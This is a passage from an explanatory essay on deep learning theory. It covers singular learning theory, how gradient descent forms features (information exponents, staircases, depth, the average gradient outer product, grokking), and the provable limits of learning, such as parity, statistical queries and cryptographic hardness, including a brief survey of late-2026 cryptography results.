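Madhow and Wang also allow for wrong labels, which the random network must memorise. If a fraction q of the labels is wrong, the error of a network of width W and suitable depth is guaranteed to be at most roughly Wq. For a width of 1,000 and 1% wrong labels, this limit is 10, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. They acknowledge that nobody could run their learner in practice, but they study it to isolate the part of generalisation that doesn't depend on the optimiser.

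### Singular learning theory

The silent units in this proof are an example of degeneracy, which means that some weights can change without affecting the function. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures how much volume degeneracy adds. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings whose expected loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, and ignoring logarithms,

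V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ

where c is a constant and λ is called the learning coefficient. At an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum with k weights, each weight must lie within about √ε of its best value, so λ = k/2. Degeneracy makes λ smaller and the volume larger.

A linear network with ten inputs and one hidden unit computes f(x) = a(b·x), where a is a single weight and b is a list of ten weights. To match a nonzero linear target, all ten products of a with the entries of b must be right, so λ = 5. If the target is always zero, it is enough for a to be near zero, whatever b is, so λ = ½. With ε = 0.0001, the volumes are proportional to 10^(−20) for the nonzero target and 10^(−2) for the zero target.

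The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over all weight settings according to how well they explain the data. After n examples, a region with average loss L gets a share of belief roughly proportional to e^(−nL)·n^(−λ). If one region has λ = 10 and another has λ = 100 but a loss that is lower by 0.01, the simpler region gets more belief until about 104,000 examples, after which the more accurate one does. In the essay *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, Jesse Hoogland uses the theory to argue that large networks aren't really overparameterised, and that broad basins are only part of the explanation. Curvature alone can't measure volume at a degenerate point, because the loss there doesn't rise like a parabola in every direction.

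Critics point out that SGD is not a Bayesian learner, and that the formulas hold for a fixed network as the number of examples goes to infinity, while practical networks often have more weights than examples. Calculating λ exactly for a large network is also infeasible, so researchers estimate it by sampling weights near a trained solution.

In 2023, Joar Skalse raised a deeper objection, that a small λ does not by itself make a function a good predictor. Adding a fixed, very complicated function h(x) to the output of every network leaves the degeneracies unchanged, but the functions with the most volume are then simple functions plus h, which would be useless on ordinary tasks. The theory can therefore explain why some functions have far more volume than others, but it does not show that, in real architectures, those functions resemble the ones people want to learn.

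### Deciding the question at realistic scale

A decisive test would take networks with ordinary real-valued weights that fit a full training set, such as CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, and estimate their typical accuracy on new images at several widths. If the volume hypothesis is right, randomly chosen networks that fit the data should make about as many errors as networks trained with well-tuned SGD, and this should remain true as the networks widen. The largest training set in Pakman and colleagues' study had 600 images, and some of their runs took more than 600 hours.

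A test that needs less compute would start from a solution found by SGD and take a random walk through weight settings that still fit the training data. If test accuracy fell steadily along the walk, that would show that SGD had found an unusually good solution. If accuracy stayed constant, the result would be harder to interpret, because the walk might not have gone far enough. Language models rarely fit every token, so for them the test would have to compare networks with the same training loss.

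Even if the volume hypothesis is correct, it doesn't explain why training is fast. In the example above, p = 2^(−100) was enough to guarantee an error rate below 0.8% from 10,000 examples. But finding the correct function would take about 10^30 random guesses on average, or 40 trillion years at a billion guesses per second. Gradient descent trains networks on far harder tasks in hours or days, because each gradient shows how to adjust every weight at once to reduce the error.

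## How do useful features form during training?

The loss scores only a network's output, so gradient descent can build a feature only if small changes towards that feature already improve the output. Theorists can calculate when this happens for the single-index model, which is the multi-index model described earlier with only one weighted sum:

y = g(u·x)

The hidden direction u is a unit vector in the d-dimensional input space, and g is a function of one variable. The only useful feature is the number u·x.

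### The first step towards a hidden direction

Take a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, random first-layer weights and an initial output of zero, and let the inputs be independent draws from a bell curve. With squared error, the first step of gradient descent moves a unit's weights w by a multiple of

v = average of y·x over all inputs, counting x as zero when the unit is inactive

Suppose y is +1 when u·x is positive and −1 otherwise. When x has many coordinates, a random w is almost perpendicular to u, so whether the unit is active is almost independent of u·x. The component of v along u is therefore about half the average absolute value of u·x, or 0.40. Positive and negative contributions cancel in every direction perpendicular to u.

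With a finite training set, they cancel only approximately. For 1,000 inputs and 10,000 examples, the leftover noise in v has a length of about 0.22. The overlap between v and u, which is the cosine of the angle between them, is then about 0.87. Random weights typically have an overlap with u of about 0.03. One large step therefore lines up every hidden unit with u, either in the same direction or in the opposite one.

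*High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (2022) proves that the first update to the whole layer is close to a rank-1 matrix, because all the units move along the same line. It also shows that if the learning rate is too small, refitting the output layer after this step gives predictions no better than refitting it before the step. When the target has several hidden directions, one step can find only one of them, but *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (2026) proves that the second step is not limited to a single direction.

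### The information exponent

The first gradient step helps much less if y = (u·x)². The inputs x and −x then have the same label, so their contributions to the gradient along u mostly cancel, leaving a small remainder from the unit's initial overlap with u.

We can separate easy targets from hard ones using a series of functions called Hermite polynomials. If z = u·x, the first three are z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. On bell-curve inputs, each polynomial is uncorrelated with the others. The information exponent k of g is the degree of the first polynomial in the series that correlates with g. It is 1 for the ±1 labels above, 2 for z² and |z|, and 3 for z³ − 3z.

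When the overlap m is small, the slope of the loss towards u is proportional to m^(k−1). This determines how many examples training needs if each step uses one new example and then rescales w to length 1. Leaving out constants, the slope raises m by ηm^(k−1) per step, while noise in the other directions reduces it by η²dm. For m to grow, the learning rate η must be below m^(k−2)/d. At that rate, m takes about d/m^(2k−4) steps to double. A random start has m ≈ 1/√d, so for k of 3 or more, the number of examples needed is about

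d^(k−1)

In *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (2020), Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath defined the information exponent and proved this rate up to logarithmic factors. Training needs a number of examples proportional to d when k = 1 and about d ln d when k = 2. When k is at least 2, training uses nearly all the examples to find a noticeable overlap, and then needs only about d more. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) proves a matching lower bound for standard SGD.

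A network in the kernel regime, like any kernel method that treats all directions alike, can't turn its features towards u, so it has to fit a general polynomial in all d inputs. This takes about d^q examples for a polynomial of degree q, according to *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024). The table compares the methods for d = 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

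| Target, with z = u·x | Exponent k | Fixed kernel | One-pass SGD | One-pass SGD, smoothed loss | SGD with reused data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z⁵ | 1 | 10^15 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| z² | 2 | 10^6 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 10^9 | 10^6 | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | 10^12 | 10^9 | 10^6 | 1,000 |

The smoothed method from *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD* (2023) averages the loss over nearby weights. This strengthens the signal relative to the noise and lowers the requirement to about d^(k/2).

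### Why reusing examples helps

Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* that SGD on the squared error can do better than d^(k/2), which theorists had suspected was its limit. In their simulations with 5,000 inputs, 15,000 examples and the target z³ − 3z, one-pass training learned nothing, but two steps on the same batch produced a clear overlap with u.

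The improvement comes from using each example a second time. The first update from an example adds a multiple of y·x to the unit's weights, so the next time x is used, the weighted sum w·x contains a multiple of y. The slope of the unit's nonlinear function then depends on y, so the second update multiplies x by terms such as y³ as well as by y. For y = z³ − 3z, the average of y·z is 0, but the average of y³·z is 324. In effect, the unit is training on a transformed label with an information exponent of 1.

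No transformation of the label can do this when the target is an even function such as z², because z and −z have the same label. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues proved that a fixed number of steps isn't enough for these targets. But Lee, Oko and colleagues showed that with more steps, a two-layer network can learn any polynomial of one hidden direction u from about d examples, apart from logarithmic factors. That is close to the minimum, since u consists of d unknown numbers.

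These results apply better to image networks, which reuse their training data, than the one-pass limits do. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues suggest that correlations between examples in different batches may also help networks learn features. This could matter for language models, which are mostly trained in a single pass over their data.

### Several directions, and new tasks

The multi-index model has r hidden directions instead of one. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022) proved in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* that a two-layer network with d inputs can learn a polynomial of degree p in these directions from about d²r + dr^p examples. For 1,000 inputs, three directions and degree 5, that is about 3 million examples, compared with 10^15 for a fixed kernel. The target's average curvature has to involve every hidden direction, or the gradient carries too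 little information about some of them.

The learned features are also useful for other tasks. If a second target depends on the same three directions, retraining only the output layer takes r^p = 243 examples, up to constant factors, regardless of the number of inputs.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, reduced the number of examples needed for the first task to roughly d. Their first layer has to train for more than a fixed number of steps, so that repeated updates can amplify the signal above the noise. It also has to stop before all the units turn towards the strongest direction and the weaker directions are lost.

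### Staircases

Some features become easy to learn only after others are in place. Suppose the inputs are +1 or −1 at random and the target is

y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

For a unit with a smooth nonlinear function σ, the update to the weight on xᵢ is proportional to the average of y·xᵢ·σ′(w·x). If the weights start near zero, σ′ is almost constant, so the update is roughly proportional to the average of y·xᵢ. That average is 1 for x₁ and 0 for every other input, so only the first weight grows.

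Once the first weight has grown, σ′ depends on x₁. The average of y·x₁·x₂ is 1 because y contains the term x₁x₂, so the second weight starts to grow. Once both weights have grown, σ′ also contains a multiple of x₁x₂, and the last term of y then makes the third weight grow.

The target x₁x₂x₃ on its own has no simpler terms to learn first. The first weight can grow only if σ′ contains a multiple of x₂x₃, and the size of that multiple is proportional to the product of the second and third weights. With 1,000 inputs and random weights of about 1/√1,000, this product is about 0.001, so the signal is roughly a thousand times weaker than the signal from the first term of the staircase.

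Abbe and colleagues named this pattern in *The staircase property* (2021). In their experiments, networks learned staircase functions from the simplest terms up, but achieved no meaningful accuracy when the target was the longest product alone. The pattern also appeared with bell-curve inputs and when training reused a fixed set of examples. *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* (2023) proves a similar result for large batches. Learning a direction in the first step makes the second gradient sensitive to other directions linked to that direction.

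A term can also add several new inputs at once. In x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, the second term adds three, which theorists call a leap of 3. Larger leaps require more data in one-pass training, much as larger information exponents do. *Repetita Iuvant* (2024) finds that reusing data allows new kinds of staircase. One example is the target He₄(z₁) + sign(z₁z₂z₃), where He₄ is the fourth Hermite polynomial and z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the input's components along three directions.

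*Chain-of-Sketch* (2024) reports staircase learning in a visual reasoning task. A model trained to colour the connected nodes of a graph first learned to colour the rightmost node, then its two neighbours, then roughly two more nodes at each stage.

### What depth adds

A two-layer network can learn useful weighted sums of the input, but features such as "eye" require more layers. In *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025) studied target functions built in stages. In one example, the target function computes √d weighted sums of d inputs, applies a cubic polynomial to each sum, and adds the results to get a single number h. Its output is a function of h.

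A three-layer network can learn each stage in turn. It needs about d^1.5 examples to find the weighted sums and about as many to combine them into h. The number it then needs to learn the final function hardly depends on d. With d = 10,000 inputs, the total is on the order of a million examples, while a fixed kernel needs around 100 million to learn even the quadratic part of the target. The deep network needs fewer examples because each layer reduces the number of dimensions left to search, from 10,000 to 100 to 1.

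The proof applies to layers trained one after another. In simulations, Dandi, Pesce and colleagues trained all three layers together with ordinary backpropagation and saw the same reduction in dimension.

Ren and colleagues, whose proof for the Random Hierarchy Model also trains one layer at a time, give three conditions under which this works:

- The final answer correlates with the low-level parts, so the lower layers have something to learn before the upper layers are useful.
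- The lower layers don't overfit to the high-level part of the target, which could make errors build up from layer to layer.
- Fitting the low-level signal produces features that the upper layers can reuse.

In *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, Amit Daniely gets the low-level signal from the labels. Each image would carry every label that applies to it, from "curved line" to "wheel" to "car", and each label must be a simple function of simpler ones. Daniely proves that networks can then learn hierarchies of any depth without being told which labels are simple. He suggests that the internet supplies something like this, since people have described the same things at many levels of detail, but notes that a training image usually comes with only one of its labels.

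### One direction at a time in linear networks

Deep linear networks can't build nonlinear features, but they show how a steady training procedure can produce sudden progress. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The target splits into perpendicular directions, or modes, each with a strength c that measures how much the output depends on it. If the weights of a two-layer network start small and aligned with these modes, each mode behaves like a separate network with two weights, a and b, and the loss ½(ab − c)². Saxe and colleagues solved this case in 2013.

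With equal weights a = b and infinitesimal steps, the product s = ab grows at the rate

ds/dt = 2s(c − s)

and if it starts at s₀, its value at time t is

s(t) = c/(1 + (c/s₀ − 1)e^(−2ct))

This is a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve. Growth is slow at first because s is small, and slow at the end because little error remains. If both weights start at 0.001, a mode of strength 1 reaches 10% of its final value at t = 5.8 and 90% at t = 8.0. Modes of strength 2, 1 and ½ are half learned at t = 3.6, 6.9 and 13.1. The loss therefore falls in steps, one for each mode, starting with the strongest.

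For L layers with equal weights, the rate becomes L·s^(2−2/L)(c − s), which makes the initial wait much longer. If each layer's weight starts at 0.001, a mode of strength 1 takes about 1,000 units of time to learn with three layers, compared with 7 with two.

In a linear convolutional network, the modes are spatial frequencies. A linear convolutional layer whose filters wrap around the edges of the input multiplies each spatial frequency by its own number. In a network of two such layers, each frequency follows the same S-shaped curve, apart from a constant factor, so the network learns an image pattern frequency by frequency. ReLU networks don't separate exactly into modes, but they can also learn in stages, as the student network with two hidden units did in the earlier teacher–student example.

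### The average gradient outer product

These models assume a known kind of target. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed a rule for the features of any trained network, in work that *Science* published in 2024. It uses the gradient of the output f with respect to the input, which measures how sensitive the prediction is to each input. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) is the matrix

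M = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

If f depends only on u·x, every gradient points along u, so M singles out that direction. The proposal, called the neural feature ansatz, is that a layer's weight matrix W satisfies

WᵀW ∝ M^s

for some power s, where the gradients in M are taken with respect to that layer's input. In words, a layer amplifies the features to which the prediction is most sensitive.

The linear network f(x) = a(b·x) satisfies this rule exactly. Its gradient is ab for every input, so M = a²bbᵀ, and WᵀW = bbᵀ. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proves the rule for linear networks with L layers and balanced initial weights, with s = 1/L. It also gives examples of nonlinear networks that can't satisfy the rule for some functions.

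Radhakrishnan and colleagues found a median correlation above 0.85 between the two sides in networks with five hidden layers trained on 121 classification tasks. In networks with two hidden layers that classify faces, the correlation in the first layer was above 0.97. Gradient descent finds features that predict the training labels, and the matrix showed that some of these are features people wouldn't have chosen. A network trained to recognise lipstick was 90.8% accurate, but it relied mainly on the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with one person's lowered its accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.2 points.

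A stronger test of the rule is to use it to create features without a neural network. A Recursive Feature Machine fits a kernel method, computes M from its predictions, uses M to stretch the input along the important directions, and repeats. In *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) measured an average accuracy of 85.1% for this method on 120 data sets, compared with 83.7% for the same kernel without feature learning.

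Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, explain why the first round can already help. They study polynomial targets that depend on a few hidden directions, with inputs of +1 or −1. A kernel learns the low-degree part of the target first. If that part involves all the hidden directions, they can be found from the gradients of this crude fit. For a degree-5 target whose quadratic part involves every hidden direction, slightly more than d² examples are enough to find the directions, while accurate prediction with the original kernel would take about d⁵.

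Boix-Adsera and colleagues object that the ansatz is an "educated guess" with no theoretical basis, and they construct training problems in which its predictions are almost unrelated to the real features. They propose a formula that must hold wherever training with weight decay λ has converged. At such a point, λW plus the gradient of the data loss is zero. Multiplying by Wᵀ and rearranging gives

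WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) Σᵢ gᵢhᵢᵀ

where hᵢ is the layer's input on example i and gᵢ is the gradient of that example's loss with respect to hᵢ. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the two sides of this formula generally matched more closely than those of the ansatz. It has a weakness of its own, though. It holds at every point where training could stop, including one where the network has merely memorised its data, so it can't explain why training reaches useful features.

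More recently, *A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies a weaker relation between the two matrices than proportionality and examines when nonlinear training creates or destroys it. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) modifies the Recursive Feature Machine to close its gap with neural networks on mathematical tasks with corrupted data.

### Edge and part detectors

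Researchers have also looked for features directly by examining individual units and the weights between them. In the 2020 article *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, which won the 2014 ImageNet contest as GoogLeNet. They searched for the images that activated each unit most strongly. Units in the first layers responded to edges and colour changes, later ones to curves and textures, and still later ones to eyes, wheels and windows.

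The connecting weights showed how the network built complex detectors from simple ones. A car detector receives positive weights from a window detector at the top of its field of view and from a wheel detector at the bottom. A dog-head detector combines units for eyes, snout, fur and tongue. Many categories share parts, so an edge detector that helps detect wheels also helps detect faces. The theorems on depth assume this kind of hierarchy.

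The evidence comes from units that the researchers chose to study, and not all units respond to just one kind of object. One responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. We also can't tell from the finished network in what order its detectors formed.

### Grokking and the trigonometric method

Modular addition is simple enough for researchers to follow a feature from start to finish. Adding modulo 113 means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113, much as hours wrap around on a clock. In 2022, Power and colleagues reported that small transformers trained on such tasks showed a long delay between memorising and generalising, called grokking.

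Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 what one of these transformers had learned. It trained on about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The final network represents each number a by cos(ωa) and sin(ωa), where ω is a multiple of 2π/113, which places the numbers around a circle. It then combines the two inputs with identities such as

cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb)

and gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(ω(a + b − c)). This score is highest when c is the correct remainder. With one value of ω, the best wrong answer would score 0.998 against 1 for the right one, so the network adds up scores from several values of ω to widen the gap. Deleting these frequencies from the network ruined its answers, which confirmed that it was using them.

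The trigonometric features grew gradually, starting while test accuracy was still poor. For a time, the network contained both the memorised answers and the general method. Weight decay then favoured the general method, because a few shared waves can fit all the pairs with smaller weights than storing thousands of answers separately would require. Test accuracy jumped once weight decay had removed most of the memorised answers. Training loss was close to zero throughout this last stage, so it could not have driven the change alone.

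Grokking can occur without a neural network or gradient descent on weights. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) reported it in Recursive Feature Machines, which learn features only by recomputing M. Boix-Adsera and colleagues repeated this for addition modulo 61, training on half the pairs, and reached 100% test accuracy. The learned matrices were made of blocks in which each row is a shifted copy of the row above. Such blocks act separately on each frequency of a wave, which links them to the transformer's sines and cosines. The neural networks in the 2024 comparison used a weight decay of 1.0, a hundred times the default in common software, so the clean features in these experiments may be due in large part to unusually strong regularisation.

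### How far the theorems are from practice

Most of the theorems on hidden directions assume that the inputs are independent draws from a bell curve. Images break this assumption because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. *The Generative Leap* (2025), which gives sharp sample requirements for multi-index models, leaves more complicated inputs to future work. Real data could be easier to learn from. For example, Damian and colleagues cite a study of parity in which an uneven distribution of inputs skewed the gradient towards the relevant ones.

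The training procedures also differ from ordinary end-to-end training.

| Proof | Network | Main changes to training |
|---|---|---|
| Ben Arous and colleagues | One unit | The form of g is known, and the weights keep a fixed length |
| Damian and colleagues | Two layers | One step on the first layer, then only the second layer trains |
| Lee, Oko and colleagues | Two layers | The layers train in turn, with specially chosen nonlinear functions |
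| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | Two layers | The layers train in turn, and the first stops early |
| Dandi, Pesce and colleagues | Three layers | The layers train in turn |

Damian and colleagues also subtract the best linear fit from the labels before training and redraw the units' biases after the first step. Zhang, Wang and colleagues exclude some staircase targets from their result and don't know whether it extends to them.

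Results for modern architectures are only starting to appear. *Asymptotics of SGD in Sequence-Single Index Models and Single-Layer Attention Networks* (2025) defines an information exponent for a single attention layer and proves that adding information about each token's position can lower the exponent but never raise it. A transformer, however, has dozens of such layers, all trained at once. Ren and colleagues describe guarantees for networks with more than three layers as rare outside the kernel and mean-field regimes, and the existing ones often rely on heavily modified algorithms or on access to the intermediate results.

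## What can gradient descent not learn?

If gradient descent builds features by following small improvements, it should fail on tasks where a partly correct feature is no better than none. The standard example is parity. The input is d random bits, each +1 or −1, and the label y is the product of the bits in a hidden subset S. A learner that has found all but one of the bits in S still predicts y no better than chance. Such failures help explain why gradient descent succeeds elsewhere, because parity must lack whatever makes photographs and text learnable.

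### A gradient that hardly depends on the target

There are 2^d subsets, so there are 2^d parity functions. Any two are uncorrelated, because their product is the parity of the bits that belong to exactly one of the two subsets, and that parity averages to zero over random inputs.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, used this fact to limit how much a gradient can reveal. For squared error, the gradient is the average of (f(x) − y)∇f(x), so the only part that depends on the target is the average of −y∇f(x). Each entry of this list is the correlation between the target and one function of x that doesn't depend on the target. Since the parities are mutually uncorrelated, the squares of a function's correlations with all 2^d of them add up to at most the function's own mean square. If G² is the mean squared length of ∇f(x), the variance of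 the gradient across targets is therefore at most

G²/2^d

At d = 50 this is about 10^−15 times G². The target's typical effect on the gradient is the square root of that, about 3 × 10^−8 times G, which is less than the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic. A batch would need around 10^15 examples to reduce its sampling noise to that level. The bound holds for every architecture, so a deeper or wider network doesn't help unless its slopes are extremely large.

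In the team's experiments, networks with one hidden layer of 10d ReLUs, which is more than enough to represent any parity, became less accurate as d increased. At around 30 bits, they did no better than guessing in a reasonable training time. The examples do contain the answer, however. With the bits written as 0 and 1, each example is a linear equation, modulo 2, for the unknown subset S. With 50 bits, 60 random examples almost always determine S, and Gaussian elimination (the schoolbook method for linear equations) finds it at once.

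Shamir had proved a similar bound for smooth inputs, rather than bits, when the label is a periodic function of a weighted sum of the inputs, such as a rapidly oscillating wave.

### Training on the whole task or on its parts

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors then built a parity problem into a vision task. Each input was a set of k images of 28 × 28 pixels, each showing a straight line that sloped up or down. The label indicated whether the number of downward-sloping lines was even or odd. One network scored each image, and a second combined the scores.

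With end-to-end training, the system learned the task for one or two images but failed completely for three or more, even after 20,000 steps. When Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained the first network on the slope of each line, 2,500 steps were enough for every number of images they tried. They measured the gradient and found that, for three or more images, its useful part was tiny compared with the noise, whereas an earlier group had blamed a similar failure on local minima. The gradient measurement agrees with the tree-network result described earlier, in which parity was hard to learn although the landscape had no bad minima of the relevant kind.

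The remedy requires extra labels. Somebody has to know that slope is the right intermediate feature and mark it on every image, which is a form of hand design.

### Statistical queries

Michael Kearns introduced a broader way to prove such limits in the 1990s, the statistical-query model. A learner in this model chooses a function Φ(x, y) with values between −1 and 1 and receives its average over the data, correct to within a tolerance τ. It has no access to individual examples. Gradient descent with very large batches fits this description, since each entry of the gradient is an average over the data.

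Kearns proved, with an argument similar to the one about variance, that no efficient learner of this type can learn parities. The label-dependent part of Φ can have a correlation above τ with at most 1/τ² parities. For all the others, "no correlation" is an acceptable answer, so that answer rules out at most 1/τ² candidates. With 100 bits and τ = 0.001, each query eliminates at most a million of about 10^30 parities. Even a network with a billion weights, which in effect makes a billion queries per step, would need about 10^15 steps.

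These bounds apply to every architecture, loss and starting point, as long as the learner uses only approximate averages over the data. They don't apply to Gaussian elimination, which requires the exact equations.

### How SGD can learn everything that is learnable

SGD can use information from individual examples, not only averages. With a batch of one, the gradient is (f(x) − y)∇f(x), so it contains that example's label. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) pointed out that the variance argument alone doesn't prove that SGD must fail, because the right algorithm could reconstruct a parity from these single-example gradients.

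Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that if any algorithm can learn a class of functions in polynomial time, then SGD on a suitable network of polynomial size can learn it too, to almost the same accuracy. The initial weights form a circuit that runs that algorithm, and the SGD updates store the examples it needs. The initial weights don't depend on which function in the class is the target. For parities, such a network could run Gaussian elimination. The result holds even with some noise in the gradients. They also proved that full-batch gradient descent with the same amount of noise can't learn random parities on any network.

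The two results are compatible because they assume different amounts of information in each gradient. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) identifies the boundary between the two cases. Suppose each batch has b examples and the computer rounds each entry of the gradient to a multiple of ρ. Replacing one example changes the batch average by about 1/b.

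- If b is below 1/(8ρ), rounding is fine enough for the network to recover individual examples, and SGD can imitate any learning algorithm.
- If b is much larger than ln(n)/ρ², for n inputs, rounding hides the difference between the batch and the whole population, and SGD can do no more than a statistical-query learner.

With ρ = 0.001 and 1,000 inputs, the first case covers batches of fewer than 125 examples and the second covers batches much larger than 7 million. The same trade-off applies to full-batch training, with the size of the training set in place of b. What gradient descent can learn therefore depends on precision relative to batch size, rather than on randomness in the choice of examples.

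The universality theorem doesn't explain practical success, because nobody starts training from weights that already encode a learning algorithm. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that training from ordinary random weights fails on any target whose correlation with random networks is small enough, even without noise. Their theorem shows that any proof of failure has to rely on assumptions about the starting weights, the precision or the noise.

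### Sparse parities and hidden progress

Parity becomes learnable when the hidden subset is small. With 51 inputs there are about 2 × 10^15 parities, but only 249,900 use exactly four bits. For parities of k bits out of n, the number of queries a statistical-query learner needs grows as n^k. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, asked whether ordinary training comes close to this limit.

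"Hidden Progress in Deep Learning" tested 15 network configurations on learning the parity of k relevant bits among n inputs, with n set to 10, 20 or 30, k set to two, three or four, and batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. In every combination, SGD learned the parity exactly within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of 25 runs for at least one learning rate. The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, though the growth became steeper for larger n. Transformers also succeeded, but less reliably with small batches.

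In most of these runs the error stayed at the level of guessing for a long time and then suddenly dropped. Although this looks like random search, the evidence suggests that the network was not just wandering until it hit the answer. Random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but Barak and colleagues saw no early successes in a million runs. The waiting time depended mainly on the initial weights and hardly at all on which batches followed. Wider networks also stopped getting faster beyond a certain size, whereas a random search would have kept speeding up with more units searching in parallel.

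Their explanation is that the gradient is larger for the relevant inputs from the start. Take one ReLU with 51 inputs, all its weights equal to 1, and the loss −y·f(x). If four inputs are relevant, the slope has size 0.0011 for each of them and 0.00007 for each of the other 47. The unit is active when most of the bits are +1, and this majority vote correlates more strongly with products of three bits, which determine the slopes for the relevant inputs, than with products of five, which determine the rest. With n inputs, k of them relevant, distinguishing the slopes from sampling noise takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples, or about 130,000 here.

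The relevant weights can therefore grow steadily while the predictions remain useless. The team found that the largest change in any weight since the start of training rose throughout the plateau, and that it behaved differently when the labels were pure noise. They also proved that a simplified network, which multiplies k weighted sums together, spends nearly all its training time at an error of at least 49%.

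Their theorem for ordinary two-layer networks is weaker than the experimental results, since it requires specially chosen initial weights and batches of about n^k examples. The experiments rule out the kernel regime as an explanation, because no fixed set of so few features could fit all the sparse parities. Some proofs analyze training one layer at a time, but in one test a deep network trained that way did no better than guessing on a parity that it learned almost perfectly when all its layers were trained together.

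### Secrets inside small networks

Gaussian elimination can learn parity, but there seem to be other targets that no efficient algorithm can learn. Cryptographers design functions whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. If a small network can compute such a function, an efficient method for learning all small networks would be able to predict its outputs without the key.

One source of these functions is learning with errors (LWE). The secret is a list s of whole numbers. Each example gives a random list a and the remainder when a·s plus a small random error is divided by some number q. Without the errors, Gaussian elimination would find s. Learning with rounding (LWR) rounds the remainder of a·s instead of adding an error, so the label is an exact function of the input.

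*Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) proved that if the learning with rounding (LWR) problem is hard, some ReLU networks with two hidden layers can't be learned in polynomial time, even with perfect labels and normally distributed inputs. An earlier result, *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (2021), needed three hidden layers and assumed that a function can stretch a short random string into a much longer one that looks random, even though each output bit depends on only a few input bits. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) uses the same assumption to prove hardness for networks with one hidden layer on inputs that lie on a manifold, so learning can be hard even when the data are low-dimensional.

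Chen and colleagues also considered a learner that can choose its own inputs and see the network's outputs. Even this learner cannot learn some networks of a fixed depth if either LWE or the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption (DDH) holds. DDH is the assumption that certain products of secret exponents are hard to recognise, and older methods of exchanging keys rely on it.

Discoveries in late 2026 tested several of these assumptions. On 26 October, OpenAI presented an algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that checking whether a logical formula can be true takes exponential time in the worst case. Finding the input of a local generator is a problem of this kind, so the algorithm solves it in less than exponential time. This does not contradict the hardness theorem, which assumes only that no polynomial-time attack exists. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's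 claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses.

In November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some lattice problems, the family that includes LWE. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the algorithm exploits algebraic structure that some systems use for efficiency. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) concludes that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, the structured versions of LWE, no longer count as hard for quantum computers. The learning theorems use plain LWE and LWR, which don't need this structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices and no better attack of any kind for ordinary computers.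 Some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the case for unstructured systems.

The status of DDH is less clear. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but the statement did not name the algorithms.

| What is hard to learn | Assumption | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
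| Two hidden layers, by statistical queries | None | Proved |
| Two hidden layers, by any efficient method | LWR | No published attack |
| Three hidden layers, by any efficient method | Local generators | No published polynomial-time attack |
| Fixed depth, with inputs of the learner's choice | LWE or DDH | LWE stands, DDH uncertain |

The theorems imply that a target can be unlearnable even when a compact network computes it and the labels are perfect. But they concern networks whose weights encode a secret and whose size grows with the number of inputs. If the network's size and the desired accuracy are fixed, a known algorithm learns ReLU networks without bias terms in time polynomial in the number of inputs. So the theorems don't imply that the small networks found in practice are hard to learn.

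### Showing the intermediate steps

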